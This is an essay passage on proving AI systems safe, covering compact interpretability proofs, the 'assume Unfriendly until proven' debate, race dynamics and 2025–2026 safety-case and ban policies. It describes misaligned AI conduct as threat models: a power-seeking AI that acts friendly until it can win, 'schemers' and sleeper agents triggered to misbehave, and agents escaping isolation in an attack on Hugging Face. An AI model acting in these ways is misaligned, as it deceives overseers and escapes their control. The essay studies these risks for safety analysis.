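Verifying a network can take much less work if people understand how it does its job. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could prove a transformer's accuracy by trying them all.

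They then studied the weights to find out how the transformers work. A transformer pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof uses this to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, and to draw conclusions about the rest from those. Other proofs use more of the explanation and take even less work:

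| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The last proof takes about 67 million times less work than trying every input, but it proves much less because Gross and colleagues couldn't explain everything in the weights. The unexplained parts look like small random errors. They may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to hold even if they combine in the worst possible way.

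This gets worse in networks with many layers. Suppose each layer can double any error it receives and add up to 0.01 of its own. After 20 layers the total error could be as much as

0.01 × (2²⁰ − 1) ≈ 10,486.

A limit this high proves nothing useful, even if the real error is tiny.

Better explanations of how a network works should make it easier to prove things about it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, because accurate, simple explanations give stronger results with less work. But researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activity of several layers of a network as a combination of shared features. In a test on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the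 method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model.

Researchers also understand large models much less well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that researchers may find one mechanism behind a behaviour without knowing whether others contribute. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the study of these mechanisms as still largely qualitative. A proof needs exact limits on what each part of the network can do.

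The proofs by Gross and his co-authors also concern average accuracy, which isn't enough for safety. A transformer that is right 99.92 per cent of the time still gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong. If each error could cause a disaster, an attacker would need to find only one.

### Evidence that a theorem applies

Before applying a theorem about an ideal agent to a network, developers need evidence that the network has the properties the theorem assumes. For the theorem about BoMAI, they would need to show that the network optimizes only for its reward in the current episode. Randomly chosen tests can show that the network probably fails rarely in similar situations. They can't show how much harm a failure could do, or how often the network would fail in situations unlike the tests.

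A theorem that allows for some error would be easier to apply to a trained network. Nayebi's theorem about corrigibility does, so developers could use it if they could prove that the network's error is small enough in every situation. Such a proof might eventually come from analyzing the network's internal workings.

Developers could also test their methods on networks with known faults, much as Google DeepMind's researchers tested theirs by putting old bugs back into Signal's code. One team could train some networks to care about what happens after an episode ends, and another could try to identify those networks from their weights. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports related early results, suggesting that its methods could help detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when they encounter a trigger.

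If the second team identified every faulty network, including some much larger than those it had practised on, this would be good evidence that its method detects deliberately planted goals. It would be weaker evidence that the method detects goals that arise by accident, because a network might represent those differently.

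## Whether an AI should be assumed Unfriendly until proven otherwise

Tests and partial proofs can make it more likely that a network is safe without proving it, so developers have to decide what to do with an AI that nobody has shown to be Friendly. MIRI's answer, summed up in a 2013 slogan, was that a Friendly AI might work with a proof, but "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

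### The argument from a small target

Yudkowsky had been making the argument behind the slogan for years. It has four premises:

1. Outcomes that are good for people are a small target among everything a powerful AI could bring about.
2. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that misses the target will probably seek power.
3. If a powerful AI turns out to be Unfriendly, people may not get a second chance.
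4. Nothing in the ordinary way of developing AI aims at the target.

Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes his attempts to explain the first premise to people who wanted to build general intelligence. When he told them how small the target was, they asked how he could be so sure that they wouldn't win the lottery. A simple model shows why the target might be small. Suppose a good future depends on 20 separate things, and designers have a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. If these chances are independent, the probability of getting all 20 right is 36 per cent. A future with 19 of the 20 might still be quite good if the AI leaves the missing one alone, but it might not be if the AI sacrifices that one to improve the others, as in the village where the AI's objective left out drinking water.

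The second premise doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make more if it controls more resources, and it has a reason to seem friendly until it is almost certain to win. The economist Bryan Caplan, who answered a version of the argument point by point in 2016, accepted this part. A commenter on his post quotes Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another, much as humans are more interested in humans than in ants. But people who take no interest in ants still destroy their nests when they build a road. Humans could also threaten an AI in ways that ants can't threaten people, by switching it off or building a rival.

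Another commenter illustrates the third premise with his own work repairing bugs that corrupted hard drives and firmware. He always started by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, but the world has no backup. In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, an AI might become much more capable very quickly, leaving people little time to react. Caplan thought this implausible and wrote that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. By the end of those ten years, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, though this is weak evidence that an AI could become superintelligent within months.

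A slow failure could also be irreversible. Suppose AI systems gradually take over running farms, ports and power stations. If people discovered after 20 years that these systems were Unfriendly, they might be unable to switch them off without starving. One of Caplan's readers hoped that a society of AIs would police its own dangerous members. Another answered that such policing might not protect humans, just as human police do very little for squirrels.

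The fourth premise has aged worst. In 2008 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who had barely thought about Friendliness, or who hoped to find the right measure of success for an evolutionary algorithm. Companies now train their models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, so they do aim at something close to the target. But they aim directly at good behaviour in training, and the delivery robot that learned to look for green doors would have scored perfectly on that. These companies have a better chance of success than people who weren't aiming at Friendliness at all, but they still have reason to check what a model has learned before relying on it where a failure would be disastrous.

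### A belief, a rule and a demand for evidence

People who say an AI should be "assumed" Unfriendly may believe that every AI without a proof of Friendliness is Unfriendly. They may instead be proposing a rule against building an AI without that proof, or they may only be saying that developers owe everyone else some evidence of safety.

MIRI's slogan for this belief is false if taken literally. Suppose two teams happen to write identical programs, and only one team proves that its program is Friendly. If the proof is sound and its assumptions are true, the other team's program is Friendly too. The slogan makes more sense as a claim about design. Someone who doesn't understand a design well enough to prove anything about it is unlikely to have made it Friendly, because Friendliness is a small target. In a December 2008 post that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky said he could see only one way to aim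 precisely enough, which was for programmers with deep insight into intelligence to create a mind whose changes to itself were provably correct or provably non-catastrophic. MIRI qualified the slogan in a footnote, saying that it didn't expect to verify a whole AI and suggesting that early systems might need proofs only for the top layer of control.

The rule appears in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where Yudkowsky concludes that he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He compares proceeding without that knowledge to stepping on ground that may contain a landmine. Someone can therefore follow the rule without believing that every unproven AI is Unfriendly.

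The demand for evidence is weaker than the rule, because developers can meet it to different degrees and with evidence other than proof. Courts make a similar demand when they presume a defendant innocent. Jurors may think most defendants are guilty and still insist that the prosecution prove its case.

Caplan objects that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry about AI, since humans aren't automatically nice either. He says the argument needs the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerous. He accepts that premise, but only because he expects governments to build dangerous AIs on purpose. He finds this no more frightening than the dangerous governments that already exist. But even the worst governments depend on soldiers, farmers and taxpayers, which limits what they can do to people. An AI that didn't need people wouldn't be limited in this way.

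Caplan's weaker premise doesn't establish the belief, but it may justify the rule, depending on how likely disaster is and how much people could lose.

### How likely Friendliness would have to be

Count the value of not building an AI as 0. Let a Friendly AI be worth a gain of G and an Unfriendly one a loss of L, and let *p* be the probability that the AI is Friendly. On average, building it is worth

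*p*G − (1 − *p*)L.

This is positive only if

*p* > L / (G + L).

If the gain from a Friendly AI is 1 and the loss from an Unfriendly one is 1,000, building the AI is worthwhile only if the probability that it is Friendly is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. If the loss is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that an AI is Friendly therefore shouldn't build it if the loss is 1,000, so she can follow the rule of assuming an AI Unfriendly until proven otherwise without believing that it is Unfriendly.

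One of Caplan's readers gives each of the argument's four steps a 50 per cent chance of being right, multiplies these to get about 6 per cent, and concludes that there is probably nothing to worry about. He confuses how likely a bad outcome is with whether the risk is worth taking. If the remaining 94 per cent is the chance that a powerful AI would be Friendly, and a Friendly AI would bring a gain of 1, building it is worth the risk when the loss from an Unfriendly one is 10. When the loss is 1,000, building it is worth 0.94 − 60 = −59.06 on average.

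Much therefore depends on how the loss compares with the gain. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* argues that the difference between a Friendly AI and no AI is big, but much smaller than the difference between a Friendly AI and an Unfriendly one. That would make L much larger than G. Someone who expected a nuclear war or a pandemic to end civilisation soon anyway would choose a smaller L, because there would be less to lose and an AI might prevent the catastrophe.

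To be 95 per cent confident that an AI's failure rate is below a threshold of one in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. They can run that many trials of a chatbot answering medical questions, but not of a superintelligence with a real opportunity to take over the world, because nobody would survive a failure. This is a good reason to want evidence other than test results when the possible loss is very large.

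A proof might not be enough either. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one of its assumptions is false, the proof alone can meet the 91 per cent threshold but not the 99.9 per cent threshold.

Even an AI that passes the threshold may not be worth building yet. Suppose a Friendly AI would bring a gain of 1, an Unfriendly AI would bring a loss of 10, and the AI has a 95 per cent probability of being Friendly. Building it now is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If ten years of research would raise the probability to 99 per cent, and the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.79. The loss from waiting would include the deaths during those ten years from diseases that the AI could have cured.

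### When rivals would build one anyway

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Anyone who insisted on solving it first would therefore probably be overtaken by someone less careful. Another commenter replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome.

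Suppose that if you don't build an AI, a rival will do so with probability *r*, and that the rival's AI will be Friendly with probability *q*. Suppose also that whichever AI comes first prevents any other. Let *t* be the old threshold, L / (G + L). Building now does better than waiting if

*p* > (1 − *r*)*t* + *rq*.

The new threshold is an average of the old one and the rival's chance of success. If the rival's AI has a 50 per cent chance of being Friendly, the thresholds are:

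| Chance that a rival builds | Threshold if the loss is 10 | Threshold if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70.5% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When a rival is certain to build, the size of the loss no longer matters, and a developer has reason to build if its AI is even slightly more likely to be Friendly than the rival's. Legg's objection is therefore serious. But the same calculation can lead everyone into disaster. Suppose two companies each think that their own AI has a 40 per cent chance of being Unfriendly, that the other company's has a 50 per cent chance, and that the other company is 90 per cent likely to go ahead. Both will race to build, although they would do much better to wait if they could make an agreement that both would keep.

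The calculation also assumes that a Friendly AI would stop the rival's AI. If it wouldn't, and a single Unfriendly AI is enough to cause a disaster, building a second AI increases the risk. If the rival's AI has a 50 per cent chance of being Friendly, adding one with an independent 90 per cent chance lowers the probability that every AI is Friendly from 50 to 45 per cent.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky suggests that AI researchers fear losing to a competitor because they can easily imagine it, while a mistake of their own that kills everyone doesn't feel real to them. He recalls realising that even the best available project could end in death, because survival requires meeting a fixed standard, however badly other projects do. This is a fair warning against treating a comparison with rivals as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that a careful developer should stand aside if a careless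 one is certain to go ahead.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, draws a different conclusion in Persuasion (2026). He points out that even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from building one without using it. He wants an international ban, and thinks governments could enforce it because advanced chips come from very few suppliers and satellites can see large data centres. An effective ban would reduce *r* in the calculation and so restore the higher threshold. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make a ban impossible to monitor within a few years.

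### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's 2010 essay disputes a claim he attributed to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, that anyone who built advanced general intelligence without a provably Friendly design would very probably end the human race. It does not dispute the demand for evidence. Goertzel couldn't find a careful written argument for the claim, so he pieced one together. It began with the premise that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. He replied that nobody was proposing to pick a mind at random, and that programmers would design the first AIs, teach them and live alongside them.

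He also doubted that human values are as fragile as the argument requires, since they have changed a great deal over the centuries and differ between societies. That is a good reason to think people can live well under many sets of values. But the people in all these societies had human bodies and needed one another, and an AI might have values outside the range found in these societies.

Goertzel wanted to build simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results, rather than try to prove an AI Friendly in advance. Developers have since followed a plan more like his than like MIRI's. They have learned a lot from weaker systems, including how to make a model that usually does what its users ask, but also that good results can fail to carry over to stronger ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)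 acknowledges that the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that developers can't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

The Hugging Face attack happened while people could still stop the agents and investigate. Goertzel could fairly count it as a success for his method, because developers discovered a problem and changed their practices. The method becomes much more dangerous when an AI could do something irreversible before anyone understands what went wrong, and developers may not be able to tell from experiments alone when they have reached that point.

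### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the institute in 2012. His first objection was that proof might make people overconfident. Suppose a brilliant team develops a theory of Friendliness, proves that its design satisfies the theory, and switches on an AI that pursues the resulting goal as hard as it can. If the theory contains a mistake, nobody will be able to correct it. Karnofsky considered such an AI extraordinarily dangerous, even if its designers had been very careful.

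He proposed building tools instead. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to follow it. A superintelligent tool could similarly suggest plans and explain them, and people could reject any they disliked. They wouldn't need proof that its goals were good, because it wouldn't act on those goals.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool needs some standard for choosing which plans to display. Google Maps can rank routes by travel time because travel time is easy to define, and a driver can tell whether a route goes through a lake. But a plan for curing cancer might involve releasing a virus that no biologist understands. If the tool ranked plans by how many tumours they removed, it could put this one first even if it had no goal of causing harm. People would need to understand the plan themselves or have good reasons to trust the tool, and finding those reasons raises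 the problem of Friendliness again.

Companies have also found that customers will pay for AI that acts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run on a user's own computer. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, who recommended tools but didn't predict that everyone would stop there. But turning a tool into an agent may require little more than a program that carries out its suggestions, so a rule that relies on AI remaining a tool needs some way to stop people from doing this.

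Karnofsky later came to see AI risk as much more serious, but his first objection still has force because it applies whether or not an agent has been proved Friendly. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the theory of Friendliness is wrong in a way that causes disaster, the design fails the 99.9 per cent threshold, however good the proof is.

### Counting goals

The claim that Friendliness is a small target looks like a counting argument, which holds that an AI will probably have a goal that is bad for people because far more goals are bad for them than good. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were answering the argument that training will probably produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well only to gain power later, because so many goals would give it a reason to scheme.

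Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned the right answers to some yes-or-no questions and is then given ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer them, and only 11 of these get at least nine right. If every way were equally likely, the network would do this well about 1 per cent of the time. In practice, trained networks often do this well on new questions, because training strongly favours some ways of answering over others.

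This is a strong objection to treating a trained AI's goals as a random draw. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that a better argument would count programs or settings of the network's weights instead of goals. Many more settings may produce a simple pattern than a complicated one, which would help explain why networks learn. The argument would then compare how many settings lead to concern for people with how many lead to some simpler goal that earns the same score in training. Nobody knows how to do that count for a large network, so the argument doesn't currently support a high probability of either outcome.

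Success on the ten new questions is also limited, because they usually come from the same source as the old ones and so resemble them. The delivery robot would pass a test in a second town full of green doors, whichever goal it had learned. An AI's goals would matter most if it already had the power to ignore its developers, and they can't train or test it in that situation.

Belrose and Pope's objection removes a reason for believing that an unproved AI is almost certainly Unfriendly, but it doesn't justify the 99.9 per cent confidence needed to build one when the loss is 1,000 times the gain. Someone who accepts their argument and raises her estimate of *p* from 5 to 90 per cent should still refuse to build the AI, unless she expects the loss to be less than nine times the gain or is worried about rivals.

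### Whether the rule is a permanent ban

If nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, a rule against building one without a proof forbids it forever. Yampolskiy and his co-author accept this consequence. They cite the precautionary principle, under which people should have positive proof that a new technology is safe before using it in the real world, and say the burden of proof should fall on companies, not the public. But they also refuse to accept merely probabilistic confidence, even in a mathematical proof, so no developer could meet that burden.

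Refusing to accept probabilities makes the rule permanent. The impossibility theorems don't do so by themselves, because they don't rule out proofs about particular systems.

A probability threshold is a more reasonable standard than certainty, though it can also lead to a permanent ban. Suppose that research never raises the probability of Friendliness above 95 per cent, and that a Friendly AI would bring a gain of 1. If an Unfriendly AI would bring a loss of 1,000, building is worth 0.95 − 50 = −49.05 on average, and a permanent ban would be the right response. If the loss is only 10, building is worth 0.45 on average, and requiring proof would needlessly deprive people of that benefit.

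A permanent ban on superintelligence would also leave a lot of AI legal. A program that predicts how proteins fold could help cure diseases without being able to run a company or win an election. How much people would lose under the ban depends on how many of the benefits of superintelligence they could get from such programs.

### Standards of proof in policy

In October 2025, prominent scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Persuasion, the signatories included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

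This standard doesn't mention proof. A proof of safety might help create a consensus, but scientists could also reach one without it, as they have about the safety of many medicines. The standard also requires public support, which concerns whether people consent to a risk rather than how large it is. A superintelligence that everyone knew to be safe would still fail the standard if most people didn't want it.

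AI companies have set themselves less demanding standards. In a 2024 post on safety cases, Anthropic called it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI's real-world safety mathematically. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, which made the absence of evidence a reason to stop. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

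A company might make this change because pausing prevents less harm if competitors are going to build powerful AI anyway. But under the new policy, the safeguards Anthropic needs before it continues depend partly on how fast other companies are moving, even though a competitor catching up doesn't make Anthropic's AI any safer.

OpenAI moved in the other direction after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, August 2026) reported that the company was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also adopted a small-scale presumption of guilt. When a monitor reports that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

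On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI would require one earlier, during training, which makes sense for a system that could do harm before its release.

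卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review these documents. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. This puts the burden on those who want to continue, because they have to satisfy every reviewer.

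The argument still only has to persuade OpenAI's own leaders, who may lose a lot of money if they stop. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and let auditors check it, which might help. By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases, and it says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. During research OpenAI keeps models off the internet, because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment. OpenAI therefore demands more evidence when a model can affect more, but it doesn't claim that an unproved model is Unfriendly.

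OpenAI has also asked for rules that bind its competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company later proposed requiring developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This would put the burden of proof on developers, but the proposal didn't specify where the first threshold should be or what safeguards would count as adequate.

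The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, contains two presumptions against advanced AI. The first would stop development of the most advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. After that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Developers could therefore overcome this second presumption with evidence, and the agency would decide how much was enough.

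The bill treats superintelligence more strictly. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy it, and the agency would supervise its destruction. Anyone who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary includes no exception for a system proved safe, so the bill's presumption against superintelligence appears to be irrebuttable, meaning that no evidence can overturn it.

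The definition is also very broad, covering any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so, as well as any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Even a Friendly AI with human-level abilities would be illegal. In a press release from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders described the target more narrowly, as "systems that humanity cannot fully control". Under that wording, a developer could at least argue that a proof of corrigibility made a system legal. The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress.
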